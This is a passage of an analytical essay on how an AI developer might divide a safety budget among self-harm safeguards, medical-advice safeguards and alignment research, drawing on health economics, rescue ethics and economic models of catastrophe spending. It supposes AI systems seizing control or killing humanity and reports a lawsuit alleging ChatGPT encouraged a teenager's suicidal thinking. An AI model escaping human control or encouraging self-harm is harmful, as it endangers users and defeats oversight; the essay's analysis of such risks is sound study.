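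Budgets can differ even when their marginal benefits are equal. One use may need to get nothing, if its first dollar does less good than the last dollar spent elsewhere. The rule of equalizing marginal benefits can fail for projects with a minimum useful size. A half-built monitoring system may prevent no harm, so a developer has to compare the finished system with whatever else the full sum would buy.

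### A self-harm safeguard, step by step

Suppose a developer has a safeguard for users at risk of suicide. The first $20 million pays for a classifier that recognizes open statements of intent and for staff who review urgent cases, which together prevent 40 deaths a year. The second $20 million extends the system to vaguer hints and less common languages, and prevents ten more deaths a year. A second safeguard catches dangerous medical advice. The analysis counts each death as 40 lost years of healthy life and does not discount later years.

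| Spending (all figures invented) | Deaths prevented | DALYs prevented | Cost per DALY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm, first $20m | 40 | 1,600 | $12,500 |
| Self-harm, second $20m | 10 | 400 | $50,000 |
| Self-harm, average over $40m | 50 | 2,000 | $20,000 |
| Medical advice, first $20m | 20 | 800 | $25,000 |
| Medical advice, second $20m | 16 | 640 | $31,250 |
| Medical advice, average over $40m | 36 | 1,440 | about $27,800 |

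With $60 million to spend, a manager who looked only at the averages would fund the self-harm safeguard in full, because its average of $20,000 is lower than the $27,800 for medical advice, and give medical advice the remaining $20 million. That would prevent 70 deaths. Funding the most cost-effective steps instead, which are the first self-harm step and both medical steps, would prevent 76. The manager would miss this by using averages, because the second self-harm step is the least cost-effective in the table.

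Averages mislead in the same way when a budget shrinks. Cutting the self-harm safeguard from $40 million to $20 million would lose 400 DALYs' worth of protection, but a manager relying on the average would expect to lose 1,000. The figure of $12,500 per DALY for the first $20 million is also an average, and the last few dollars of that sum probably achieve less than the first few.

The table also shows the developer's threshold. With $60 million, it funds a step at $31,250 per DALY and turns down one at $50,000, so its threshold lies between those figures. With only $40 million, it would have to turn down the step at $31,250 as well. The threshold depends on the budget and the available projects, so nobody in the company has to decide what a year of life is worth.

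That also limits what the threshold can justify. NICE has to take the health budget as given, but a developer's executives set their own safety budget. If they decline to fund the second self-harm step at $50,000 per DALY, the table justifies only putting other safety work first. It doesn't show that the ten deaths would cost too much to prevent, because the executives could pay for the step from revenue or from money now spent on research on stronger models.

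A developer would also struggle to get the numbers needed for this analysis. Claxton and colleagues could compare 152 local budgets, but a developer has only one. It could introduce a safeguard in some places before others, but deaths are rare enough that the difference might be hard to detect, and delaying protection to make a comparison would also raise an ethical problem. To assess a measure against catastrophic risk, the developer would also need the probability of a catastrophe, which past records can't supply.

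### Which harms fit the units?

Deaths and injuries convert to DALYs fairly easily. Mental illness converts only through a weight for how bad a year of it is, and the choice of weight can change the ranking. NICE recently adopted a new way of scoring patients' quality of life. Lamb (2026), writing for a trade association in *NICE has updated how it values quality of life*, warned that the change could restrict access to medicines that improve life without extending it. A developer choosing a weight for depression would face the same difficulty. The higher the weight, the stronger the case for fixing chatbots that make many users somewhat unhappy rather than preventing a few suicides.

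Fraud losses are measured in money, so ranking them against deaths requires an exchange rate between dollars and DALYs. Suppose a $20 million fraud project would save victims $30 million, while the second self-harm step costs the same and prevents 400 DALYs. If a DALY is worth $100,000, the self-harm step is worth $40 million and ranks first, but at $50,000 per DALY it is worth only $20 million and ranks second. The developer can't use its own threshold as the exchange rate, because that threshold reflects what its budget can buy and would fall if the budget did. A dollar total also counts a $5,000 theft the same whether the victim is a pensioner or a millionaire.

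Privacy harms are harder to measure. If a chatbot reveals one user's medical history to another, the victim may lose a job or suffer anxiety, and an analyst can estimate both. But many victims never find out, and they have still lost control over who knows about their illness. DALYs and financial losses don't measure that loss. They also miss the harm to a child whose image appears in fabricated abuse material without the child's knowledge, and it would be absurd to value that harm at zero until the child becomes ill.

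Adding up gains and losses can miss discrimination entirely. If a hiring tool unfairly rejects a qualified woman and recommends an equally qualified man at the same salary, she loses what he gains, so total income doesn't change. The harm lies in who got the job and why, which a sum across everybody cannot capture. An analyst could add a penalty for unfairness, but would have to set its size by moral judgement rather than measurement.

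Loss of trust is hard to convert into a common measure of harm because it can hurt or help people. Those who stop relying on a chatbot after a scandal may miss good advice or avoid bad advice, so the harm depends on whether their earlier trust was justified. Companies also profit from trust, and could easily count lost sales as harm to the public.

A developer can still use cost-effectiveness analysis for the harms that fit it, as long as it lists the others beside the cost-effectiveness ratio. Some of those others are better treated as constraints on how the budget is spent. For example, a company would still have to remove sexual images of children, even if it could avert DALYs at a lower cost by spending the money elsewhere.

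### Oregon's list and the fairness of QALYs

Oregon tried to rank a whole health service by cost and benefit so that it could extend Medicaid, the public insurance scheme for Americans with low incomes, to more people by covering fewer treatments. In May 1990 an 11-member commission published a preliminary ranking of 1,600 services. Education Week's *Child Advocates Take Aim at Ore. Health-Care Plan* (1990) reported that the ranking took account of costs, benefits and the preferences of 1,001 residents polled by telephone. The commission used the standard method, which Hadorn describes as dividing each service's cost by its expected benefit. A state that then pays for services from the top of the list until the money runs out should get the most health for its budget.

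The resulting list ranked tooth caps above emergency surgery for appendicitis, and the commission withdrew it after widespread criticism. The commission then sorted services into broad categories based on public values and its own judgement. According to Coffman, the later system ranked services within each category by their effect on health and how well they worked, and used cost only to break ties.

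Oregon's 1990 list failed largely because of its data, although many people took it as proof that ranking by cost-effectiveness is unacceptable. Surgery for appendicitis ought to do very well on such a ranking. If an operation costs $5,000 and gives a young patient 40 more years (invented but reasonable figures), it costs $125 per year of life. Tengs, Meyer and colleagues (1996), in *Oregon's Medicaid Ranking and Cost-Effectiveness*, compared Oregon's lists with published cost-effectiveness studies. The 1990 list had a correlation of −0.08 with the published estimates, where 1 would be a perfect match, so it was essentially unrelated to them. The 1991 list, which gave cost a much smaller role, had a correlation of 0.39. A developer with poor estimates of what its safeguards do could produce rankings as strange as the 1990 list.

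Even with better data, cost-effectiveness analysis would face the objection that it can rank a very cheap treatment for a minor complaint above an expensive one that saves lives. This can happen because the method adds up benefits across people, so small benefits to many can exceed a large benefit to one.

Another objection is that cost-effectiveness analysis can discriminate against disabled people. In August 1992 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) rejected Oregon's revised plan. HHS's *Medicaid* (1992) gives the main reason as discrimination against disabled people, in violation of the Americans with Disabilities Act. HHS approved the plan in 1993, after further changes. QALYs can produce this kind of discrimination. If two patients each gain ten years, and one has a disability that reduces the quality score to 0.6, saving that patient counts as six QALYs and saving the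 other as ten.

This problem affects self-harm safeguards because many of the people at risk have a long-term mental illness. If their remaining years scored 0.6, the first step in the running example would yield 960 QALYs instead of 1,600, and its cost per QALY would rise from $12,500 to about $20,800. The safeguard would look less cost-effective because the people it protects are ill. Standard DALY accounting avoids this by giving every year lost to early death full weight, whatever the person's health. It still counts an older person's death as a smaller loss than a teenager's, which some people consider fair and others do not.

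### Severity weights

NICE has addressed part of the fairness problem by giving extra weight to severe illness, multiplying some QALYs by 1.2 or 1.7 since 2022. *From Health Technology Assessment to Clinical Guidelines*, by Gentilini, Hawksworth and colleagues, describes these weights as still in use. The weight depends on how much healthy life patients stand to lose under existing care, compared with other people of their age and sex. According to OHE, the weight is 1.2 for an absolute loss of 12 to 18 QALYs or a proportional loss of 85 to 95 per cent. It is 1.7 for an absolute loss of 18 QALYs or more, or a proportional loss above 95 per cent. When the two tests give different weights, NICE uses the larger. For example, a patient who would normally expect 20 QALYs but now expects two has lost 18 QALYs, or 90 per cent. The absolute loss qualifies for 1.7 and the proportional loss for 1.2,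 so NICE uses 1.7. With that weight, NICE could accept a drug costing £59,500 per unweighted QALY at the top of its new standard range.

Whether the public wants extra weight given to severe diseases is disputed. NICE cites evidence that people in the UK place a high value on treating the most severe diseases, and support in two consultations, though it wants more research on how large the weights should be. Naci and colleagues cite national surveys that found no public support for valuing these patients' health gains more highly. The consultations are weaker evidence than the surveys because they included drug companies that benefit when the NHS can pay more.

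The patients who lose care when the NHS pays for a new drug may be just as ill as those who receive it, and Claxton and colleagues argue that any weight on the health gained must also apply to the health lost. In the running example, a weight of 1.7 on every prevented death would not change the order of the four steps. It would matter only when comparing deaths with milder harms.

A safeguard might not qualify for the severity weight. NICE calculates severity for a group of patients who already have a disease, but a self-harm safeguard covers everyone who uses the product. If the developer counts only the 40 people who would have died, each loses 40 healthy years and easily qualifies. Averaged over 50 million users, the same loss is about 17 minutes per person, and the weight is 1.

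## Should identifiable victims of today's AI come first?

Many people would find it offensive to average a few deaths over 50 million users, because the harm falls on the people who die, and their families know their names. Doctors, philosophers and health planners have argued for decades about whether identifiable victims should come first.

Jonsen (1986), in *Bentham in a box*, compared modern health planners to Jeremy Bentham, the philosopher who wanted to settle moral questions by adding up pleasures and pains. Jonsen also coined the term "rule of rescue" for the imperative people feel to save identifiable individuals from avoidable death. McKie and Richardson (2003), in *The rule of rescue*, described how this rule conflicts with cost-effectiveness analysis. The rule favours identifiable lives over statistical lives, which are saved or lost without anyone knowing whose they are, and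 saving life over other kinds of treatment.

A typical rescue involves an identifiable victim, an urgent danger, and near-certain death if nobody helps. Often, only some of these features are present. A patient with a slow fatal disease is identifiable but may not need help this week. A flood warning is urgent, but nobody knows who will drown. A motorcyclist who refuses to wear a helmet is identifiable but will probably survive the year.

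Australia's drug-funding committee, PBAC, uses a version of the rule of rescue that doesn't depend on knowing who the patients are. Its *5.4 Basis for any claim for the ‘rule of rescue’* lists four conditions: no other treatment exists in Australia, the disease is severe and leads to early death, very few patients have it, and the drug helps enough to count as a rescue. A drug that meets all four has a better chance of public funding.

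### Complaints from individuals

The most developed defence of the rule comes from contractualism, the moral theory of the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. On this theory, an action is right if one can justify it to each affected person separately. Many small complaints can't together outweigh one grave one, so it would be wrong to let one person die to spare any number of others a headache.

To apply this to risks, contractualists have to decide how strong a complaint is when nobody knows who will be harmed. In *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015), Johann Frick proposed weighting each person's complaint by their probability of suffering the harm. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, explains the proposal with Frick's example, in which a virus will kill a million children unless they receive one of three vaccines.

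| Vaccine | What happens to the million children | Strongest complaint beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All survive, each with one paralysed leg | Certain paralysis of a leg |
| 2 | Each has a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death | A 0.1% risk of death |
| 3 | 999,000 stay healthy and 1,000 known children die | Certain death |

Vaccines 2 and 3 would each lead to about 1,000 deaths, but Frick ranks vaccine 2 first, vaccine 1 second and vaccine 3 last. Anyone thinking only of one child's interests would accept a 0.1 per cent risk of death to save the child's leg. If full health is worth 10 and life with a paralysed leg is worth 8, vaccine 2 has an expected value of 9.99 for every child, compared with 8 for vaccine 1. But nobody could offer that justification to the 1,000 children for whom vaccine 3 is certain not to work.

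Frick applied similar reasoning to HIV in Africa, arguing that patients who are already ill have a special claim to treatment even if prevention would save more lives. Frick allowed that a large enough difference in the number of lives saved could outweigh this claim.

Rüger mainly objects that the theory gives too much weight to ignorance. Suppose a villain has put 26 hostages in separate glass boxes, one made of ordinary glass and 25 of thick glass. You must let him shoot either at the ordinary box, which would kill the person inside, or at the other 25, which would leave the people inside alive but disfigured and reduce their well-being from 10 to 9.5. If you can see that Zeta is in the ordinary box, contractualism requires you to save her. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has an expected well-being of about 9.62 if the villain shoots at the ordinary box and 9.52 if he shoots at the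 others. Frick's theory then favours letting the person in the ordinary box die. Rüger finds it hard to see why making the boxes opaque should make that acceptable, although some people would accept the gamble if they were hostages themselves.

Żuradzki (2018), in *The normative significance of identifiability*, adds that on Frick's theory a duty can depend on how willing the decision-maker is to find out who is at risk. For example, the children a vaccine will fail have decisive complaints if a cheap genetic test would identify them, but only a small risk to complain about if the test is very expensive.

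### Concentrated risk and a society that rescues

Norman Daniels defends a preference for identified people by arguing that concentrated risk is worse than dispersed risk. Suppose Alice will certainly die without help, and so will one of four other people, but nobody knows which. Each of the four has a 75 per cent chance of surviving without help, so Alice is worse off than any of them. Żuradzki replies with a case in which all five will die unless somebody acts, and the choice is between saving Anthony for certain and saving one of the other four at random. Choosing the four would spread the chances more fairly, so Daniels's principle sometimes counts against the identified person.

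McKie and Richardson defend the rule of rescue without relying on complaints. They argue that rescues make people better off by strengthening their belief that they live in a community that places great value on life. But they also think that fairness forbids discriminating on irrelevant grounds, and that being identifiable seems to be one. Verweij (2015), in *How (Not) to Argue for the Rule of Rescue*, likewise finds solidarity a more promising basis for the rule than contractualism, but of limited relevance to dividing a health budget.

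The basic case against putting identifiable victims first is that unidentified people die just as surely. In the debate over HIV, Dan Brock and Daniel Wikler wrote that "statistical lives saved are just as real as identified lives saved". Nobody can name the children a vaccination campaign saves, either before or after it, but their lives are worth no less. Valuing identified and statistical lives equally is a sound rule for budgets, though it leaves room for exceptions in an emergency.

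### Do people really favour identified victims?

Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, tested whether identifying a victim affects giving even when it reveals nothing about the victim. They gave students $10 each, took it back from half of them at random, and let the others share theirs with someone who had lost the money. Some drew the recipient's number before deciding how much to give, and others drew it afterwards. Those who drew first gave $3.42 on average, and those who drew afterwards gave $2.12, a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations.

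In a second experiment, 234 people in Pittsburgh could donate some of a $5 payment towards a house for a needy family. They gave $2.93 on average when the charity had already chosen the family and $2.33 when it had not, although neither group learned which family it was. The difference is about 0.26 standard deviations and only just statistically significant.

Later evidence is much weaker. Lee and Feeley's 2016 meta-analysis combined 41 effects from 22 experiments and found an average correlation of 0.05 between identifying a victim and helping, so identification explained about 0.25 per cent of the variation in helping. When Maier and colleagues reanalysed those studies and corrected for publication bias, the estimated correlation fell to 0.002.

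Maier and colleagues also repeated a well-known experiment from *Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2007). The original found that teaching people about the identifiable victim effect made them give less to identified victims but no more to statistical ones. The replication, with about 1,000 participants, found no identifiable victim effect, so there was no bias for the teaching to correct. FORRT's database of replications lists it as failed, in an entry also titled *Sympathy and callousness*. The donations were hypothetical, so the replication doesn't rule out an effect on real giving. Still, *Narrative over Numbers* (Raiyan, 2026) goes too far in calling the effect one of the most robust findings in moral psychology.

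Institutions can favour identified victims even if individual donors don't. The 2010 rescue of 33 Chilean miners trapped by a cave-in cost an estimated $10 million to $20 million, or roughly $300,000 to $600,000 per miner. Daniels, Cohen and Eyal (2015), in *Identified versus Statistical Lives*, point out that Chile had earlier passed up more cost-effective safety measures. Journalists need someone to write about, and courts generally need a plaintiff who has suffered an injury. An AI company faces pressure from both the press and the courts, even if its own staff don't favour identified victims.

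### England's Cancer Drugs Fund

England gave one group of seriously ill patients a separate budget from 2010 through the Cancer Drugs Fund, which paid for cancer drugs that NICE had rejected as poor value or had not yet assessed. The National Audit Office reported in 2015 that the fund had spent £968 million on about 74,000 patients by March of that year. It spent £416 million of that in the final year, against a budget of £280 million.

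That is about £13,000 per patient. If the NHS could have produced a QALY elsewhere for £15,000, the average patient needed to gain about ten months in full health for the fund to break even. Aggarwal and colleagues (2017) examined the 47 drug uses the fund covered in January 2015. Only 18 had trial evidence of longer survival, and the median gain among those was 3.1 months. Some of the others may have helped in ways the trials missed, but the health service had not collected the outcome data that could have shown this.

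In 2016 the government put NICE in charge of deciding which drugs the fund covers. The fund now pays for promising drugs for a limited time while doctors collect evidence, and drug companies cover any overspending.

The fund is an imperfect test of the rule of rescue, because most of its drugs delayed death rather than preventing it, and ministers didn't know who the patients would be. But it shows how a protected budget can grow without evidence that the spending works. A developer could make the same mistake with a fund for victims of its products or with one for alignment research.

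### From the Raine case to new safeguards

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. In August his parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thinking and helped isolate him from his family. In its court response, OpenAI denied causing his death and argued that ChatGPT had repeatedly directed him to seek help.

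On the day of the lawsuit, OpenAI acknowledged in a post that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. In September it introduced parental controls, including alerts to parents when a teenager appeared to be in acute distress. In October it described changes to how ChatGPT responds to people in crisis, made with advice from more than 170 clinicians. In January 2026 it began using age prediction to apply protections for teenagers to more accounts.

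The timing suggests that the case sped up this work, but OpenAI had already begun some of it. The company did not publish what the work cost or which other projects lost staff to it, so outsiders cannot tell whether it took money or staff from other safety work.

None of these changes could help Adam Raine, but they protect other users whom nobody can name in advance. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 per cent of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. That was 1.2 million of its about 800 million weekly users. Raine's case drew attention to the risk to this much larger group. A catastrophe that has not happened has no named victim, so attention to a victim can't correct a shortage of money for preventing it.

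Helping a user who is in crisis now is closer to a real rescue. The company can identify the account and the danger may be urgent, although most people who have suicidal thoughts do not die by suicide. This supports paying for a quick human response, but it gives much less support to the rest of the budget for present harms, such as training a better classifier for next year's users.

Frick's theory gives awkward results here. The first $20 million spent on the hypothetical self-harm safeguard prevents 40 deaths among 50 million users. That lowers the average user's risk by less than one in a million, so each user has only a tiny complaint if the company doesn't fund it. Now suppose a classifier finds that all 40 deaths would occur among 75,000 users. Their average risk is about 1 in 1,900, which makes their complaints more than 600 times as strong. A company could therefore keep its users'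 complaints weak by never looking for the people in danger, which is a practical version of Żuradzki's objection.

### Is causing harm different from failing to rescue?

In *Collectivizing Rescue Obligations in Bioethics*, Garrett criticizes bioethicists for treating rescues as random, unavoidable events whose context doesn't matter. For an AI developer, that context includes having built the product, so it owes more than a bystander who had no part in causing the danger. If the product contributed to a death, the company owes the family amends and owes other users a serious effort to prevent it from happening again.

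These duties don't cover every death a safeguard could prevent. Suppose the chatbot would have contributed to ten of the 40 deaths in the example, and would have missed a chance to help the other 30 people, who were already in danger. The company has a duty not to harm the ten, but only a weaker duty to rescue the 30. In practice it may be unable to tell the two groups apart. OpenAI and the Raine family, for example, dispute causation.

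Money to repair past harms should also come from outside the safety budget. The second step of the developer's medical-advice safeguard prevents 16 deaths for $20 million. If the developer took $10 million from it to compensate victims of an earlier mistake, about eight other people might die.

The duty not to harm doesn't require a known victim. A builder who leaves a balcony loose wrongs whoever later falls from it, even if nobody could have predicted who would fall. A developer that trains a dangerous system likewise creates a risk, rather than failing to remove one that somebody else created. Its duty therefore extends to people its future systems may harm, and meeting that duty may sometimes require delaying a system rather than spending more on safeguards.

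One could reply that future victims have weaker claims because they may never exist. Zameska (2025) makes this argument carefully in *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*. Suppose you must either fire at a person with a revolver that has one of its six chambers loaded, or destroy a box that has a one-in-six chance of containing somebody. The expected number of deaths is the same, but Zameska argues that you should destroy the box, because the person facing the revolver certainly exists and is owed a justification.

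Zameska's argument does little to weaken the case for preventing an AI catastrophe in the next decade or two, because most of the victims would be people who are alive now. Like the person facing the revolver, they already exist, and only the outcome is uncertain. The argument would reduce only the weight given to people not yet born.

Weighting complaints by probability could even favour work on catastrophes. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a $20 million alignment project removed a 1 in 100,000 chance of a catastrophe that would kill everyone. The project would lower each person's risk of death about 12 times as much as the self-harm safeguard lowers the average user's. The philosopher Francis argues on different grounds that it is sometimes right to prevent a small risk of serious harm to a great many people instead of certain harm to a few.

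Identifiable victims have a special claim to compensation and to help in an emergency. Outside those cases, an unknown teenager who will use a chatbot next year and an unknown person whom a later system might kill have the same kind of claim on the developer. But the developer can estimate the teenager's risk from millions of conversations, and has no comparable record for estimating the other person's risk.

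## How much of the budget is a small chance of catastrophe worth?

A developer can check roughly whether a self-harm safeguard works by looking at what happens to users. But if alignment research prevents a catastrophe, nobody can be sure that the catastrophe would otherwise have happened. To compare the two, the developer has to estimate how much the research lowers the probability of catastrophe, and a small change in that estimate can change how the whole budget should be divided.

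### Adding alignment research to the example

Suppose the developer in the running example could also spend $20 million on alignment research. The research would lower the probability of a catastrophe by 1 in 100,000, and the catastrophe would kill 10 million people. (These figures are invented, like the rest of the example.) At 40 years of healthy life lost per death, the catastrophe would cause 400 million DALYs, so the research prevents 4,000 expected DALYs at $5,000 each. The first $20 million of the self-harm safeguard prevents 1,600 DALYs at $12,500 each, so the research looks two and a half times as cost-effective.

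If the research lowers the probability by only 1 in a million, it prevents 400 expected DALYs at $50,000 each. That is no better than the second self-harm step, the least cost-effective in the example. A tenfold error in such a small number would be easy to make and would move alignment research from the top of the list to the bottom.

Break-even analysis works out how large the research's effect would have to be to match the alternative, so the developer doesn't need a precise estimate of the actual effect. For the first self-harm step, the break-even effect is 1,600 ÷ 400 million, or 4 in a million.

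| Reduction in probability from $20m of alignment research (invented) | Expected DALYs prevented | Cost per DALY | Equally cost-effective step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 in a million (1 in 100,000) | 4,000 | $5,000 | None |
| 4 in a million | 1,600 | $12,500 | Self-harm, first $20m |
| 2 in a million | 800 | $25,000 | Medical advice, first $20m |
| 1.6 in a million | 640 | $31,250 | Medical advice, second $20m |
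| 1 in a million | 400 | $50,000 | Self-harm, second $20m |

The right comparison depends on the size of the budget. With only $20 million, the developer has to choose between the research and the first self-harm step, so the research deserves funding only if it lowers the probability of catastrophe by more than 4 in a million. With $60 million, the developer can pay for the first self-harm step and both medical-advice steps. Funding the research would then mean giving up only the weaker medical-advice step, so the threshold falls to 1.6 in a million.

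These numbers are easier to judge when split into the probability of the catastrophe and the share of that probability that the research removes. A reduction of 4 in a million is 1/2,500 of the risk if the catastrophe has a 1 per cent chance of happening, but 1/25 of the risk if the chance is 1 in 10,000, which is a lot to expect from $20 million.

The break-even point also depends on what counts as a catastrophe. California's law sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, while some researchers worry about human extinction.

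| Deaths in the catastrophe | DALYs lost | Reduction in probability that matches the first self-harm step |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2,000 | 80 percentage points |
| 10,000 | 400,000 | 0.4 percentage points |
| 10 million | 400 million | 4 in a million |
| 8 billion | 320 billion | 5 in a billion |

To compete with the safeguard, a project to prevent an event that kills 50 people would have to make that event unlikely when it had been nearly certain. A project to prevent human extinction could compete even if it reduced the risk by far too little to measure.

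DALYs also leave out some of what people fear. If an AI system permanently took control from humans but kept everybody healthy, the loss in DALYs would be zero. A developer that considers this a disaster has to use its own judgement to put a value on it, as it does for privacy violations and discrimination.

### Discounting

The self-harm safeguard prevents deaths this year, but the catastrophe might be ten years away. Economists usually discount later benefits, counting them a little less for each year of delay. At 3.5 per cent a year, a standard rate in British health economics, a benefit in ten years counts for 1 ÷ 1.035^10, or about 71 per cent, of the same benefit now. The 4,000 expected DALYs become about 2,840, and each costs about $7,050 instead of $5,000. The break-even with the first self-harm step rises from 4 to about 5.6 in a million.

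A consistent analyst would also discount the 40 years of life lost in each death, which would reduce them to about 21. This doesn't affect the ranking, because it applies equally to deaths from self-harm and deaths in a catastrophe.

The choice of discount rate makes a moderate difference over ten years. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* reports that US regulators run their analyses at both 3 and 7 per cent, and at 7 per cent the 4,000 DALYs would shrink to about 2,030. Uncertainty about the effect of the research matters more, since it could easily change the answer tenfold. But over a century, even a rate of 3.5 per cent would reduce 4,000 DALYs to fewer than 130.

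The usual reasons for discounting are that money spent now could have earned a return elsewhere, and that people prefer benefits sooner. That preference is a weak reason to discount other people's lives, because a death in ten years is as bad for the victim as a death today. The argument about returns is stronger. A developer could invest the $20 million and pay for more research later, though that research might come too late to help.

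### Jones on how much society should spend

Economists have tried to calculate how much to spend on preventing an AI catastrophe. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) has the simplest model, which relies on the value of a statistical life. This value is based on what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of death. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to lower their risk by 1 in 10,000, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. US agencies use values of around $10 million or more. At that value, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than the US economy produces per person in a year.

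Jones assumes that AI poses a one-off 1 per cent risk of human extinction in ten years' time. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. Each extra dollar reduces the risk by less than the one before. Society chooses what share of its income to spend on safety over the ten years, and gives up that much consumption. The best choice is 15.8 per cent of GDP every year, which lowers the risk from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent.

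| Jones's assumptions | Best share of GDP each year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| The risk is 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Spending can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes four-fifths of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

The best share is lower when spending is much less effective than in the baseline, because spending that barely works isn't worth much money. It is also lower when spending is much more effective, because society doesn't need to spend as much.

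In Jones's model, the best amount to spend is nothing if even the first dollar buys less than a dollar's worth of safety. In the baseline, the first dollar buys about three dollars' worth, but if the risk were 0.1 per cent, it would buy only about 30 cents' worth. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with a wide range of assumptions. The best share averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP and was zero in about a third of the simulations.

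### Growiec and Prettner's planner

Growiec and Prettner get even larger numbers in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2026). They imagine a benevolent planner in a world where an AI system has taken over the most important decisions. The economy grows much faster as a result, but the system might kill everyone. The planner can remove the danger completely by giving up a fixed share of the world's consumption every year, forever.

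Their best-known result assumes a 1 per cent chance that the system's goals are wrong from the start and it kills everyone immediately. If that doesn't happen, there is another 1 per cent chance that its goals go wrong later, nobody can correct them, and everyone dies after 50 years. They also assume that each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing. The planner would then pay about 12 to 98 per cent of consumption a year, depending on the discount rate and how fast the economy grows.

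Growiec and Prettner misleadingly present this as what the planner would pay even on the AI researcher Yann LeCun's very low estimate of the danger, below 0.01 per cent. To match LeCun's figure, they combine the two 1 per cent risks with a 50 per cent chance that such powerful AI arrives and a 1 per cent chance that it then takes over. But they calculate the payment from the moment of takeover, so they assume that an event with a 0.5 per cent probability has already happened.

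Their assumption about wellbeing makes it easy to correct for this. If the discount rate is 3 per cent and the economy grows by 30 per cent a year, the planner would pay about 25 per cent of consumption after a takeover. A planner who didn't know whether there would be a takeover, and gave it a 0.5 per cent chance of happening immediately, would pay only about 0.14 per cent. World consumption is roughly $80 trillion a year, so that is more than $100 billion a year. The corrected figure still supports their conclusion that the world spends too little on alignment, provided the money removes the danger.

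The results also depend on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If it loses value faster than in the main case, which Growiec and Prettner think is realistic, even enormous wealth adds little to wellbeing and is hardly worth any risk of extinction. The planner would then give up almost all consumption to avoid the danger, or refuse to build the system.

### Gan on who should give up compute

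Gan's model compares taking extra safety compute from customers with taking it from capability research. It covers 18 months in which AI systems progress from automating coding to outperforming the best human experts. The only danger it includes is a permanent loss of human control, which Gan gives a 75 per cent probability if the developer keeps 5 per cent of its compute on safety. That probability comes from an AI Futures Project scenario, and Gan doesn't present it as an estimate.

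Slowing capability research gives safety researchers more time to learn before each level of capability arrives, but it also leaves the world exposed to each level for longer. At the allocation Gan examines, moving a given share of compute from capability research to safety reduces the danger 25 per cent more than moving the same share from customers.

Whether that justifies the delay depends on how many of the research chips customers can use after the 18 months. Gan finds that customers should give up the chips if they would end up with more than 63.5 per cent of all compute, and that capability research should contribute if customers would end up with less.

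The answer also depends on how the developer divides its chips at the start. If more than 64 per cent go to capability research, the developer loses so little by slowing that research that it should take some chips from it whatever happens afterwards. Gan calculates from Anthropic's accounts that at least 73 per cent of the company's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went on something other than paying customers. This suggests taking chips from capability research, but the 73 per cent includes free users and the company's own use of its models, so the research share could be below 64 per cent.

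The timing of safety research matters too. If customers give up about 11.5 per cent of the value of their service over the 18 months, a constant safety share of about 15 per cent lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 58 per cent. Doing most of the safety research early lowers it to about 51 per cent, because early findings reduce the danger at every later stage. A developer that invests its safety money now to buy more research later could therefore lose more than it gains.

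### Why these models don't divide a safety budget

Jones calculates how much consumption society should give up for safety, as do Growiec and Prettner, and Gan examines which other use of compute should shrink. They all treat safety as a single activity that prevents extinction or loss of control. Their models leave out fraud, abuse and self-harm, so the results can't show that an alignment project should take money from a self-harm safeguard.

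The models are better arguments for a larger total safety budget than for a particular way of dividing it. The four safeguard steps and the alignment research in the running example cost $100 million together, so a developer that raised its safety budget from $60 million to $100 million could pay for all of them. The models also count the benefits to society as a whole. A company that prevents a catastrophe receives only a tiny part of those benefits, so its executives may decide to spend much less than Jones's calculation supports.

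### Nobody has measured what the spending does

All three models rely on assumptions about how far spending on safety reduces the danger. Growiec and Prettner assume that it removes the danger entirely. Gan sets the productivity of safety research to fit a judgement from the AI Futures Project, which Gan takes to mean that a 12-month pause at the start would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 40 per cent. Jones simply picks a plausible number.

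In *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, praised Jones for taking on an important question despite the lack of data, but questioned this step in the argument. Jones had compared AI with Covid-19. Lashkari pointed out that the costs of fighting Covid were well defined, while it is less clear what an investment against an AI catastrophe would consist of. Many proposed measures would also slow AI development, so their cost would include lost progress as well as money.

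Jones's simulations partly answer this objection, because about two-thirds of them support spending at least 1 per cent of GDP despite the wide range of assumptions. But Jones chose to treat the share of the risk that spending can remove as equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100 per cent, an average of 50 per cent. Someone who suspects that alignment research hardly works would choose mostly low values, and many more of the simulations would then support spending nothing.

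A developer that funds only what it can measure still relies on a judgement about something unmeasured. In the running example, giving alignment research none of the $60 million makes sense only if the research would lower the probability of catastrophe by less than 1.6 in a million, and nobody has measured that reduction. Whether or not it funds the research, the developer has to judge if the reduction would exceed this break-even figure.

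Lashkari also raised the possibility that people should treat unknown probabilities more cautiously than known ones, for example by planning for the worst plausible value. Caution alone doesn't settle how to divide the budget, however. Planning for the highest plausible probability of a catastrophe favours spending more on research to prevent one, but planning for the worst plausible result of that research, which is no effect, favours spending less.

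### Tiny chances of enormous benefits

Even a developer that trusts its estimates might hesitate to follow expected value in every case. Suppose a project has a one-in-a-trillion chance of making 100 trillion future lives possible. Its expected benefit is 100 lives, compared with 40 for the first self-harm step. If the chance were one in a quadrillion instead, the expected benefit would be only a tenth of a life, so the budget would depend on a difference in probability that nobody can check.

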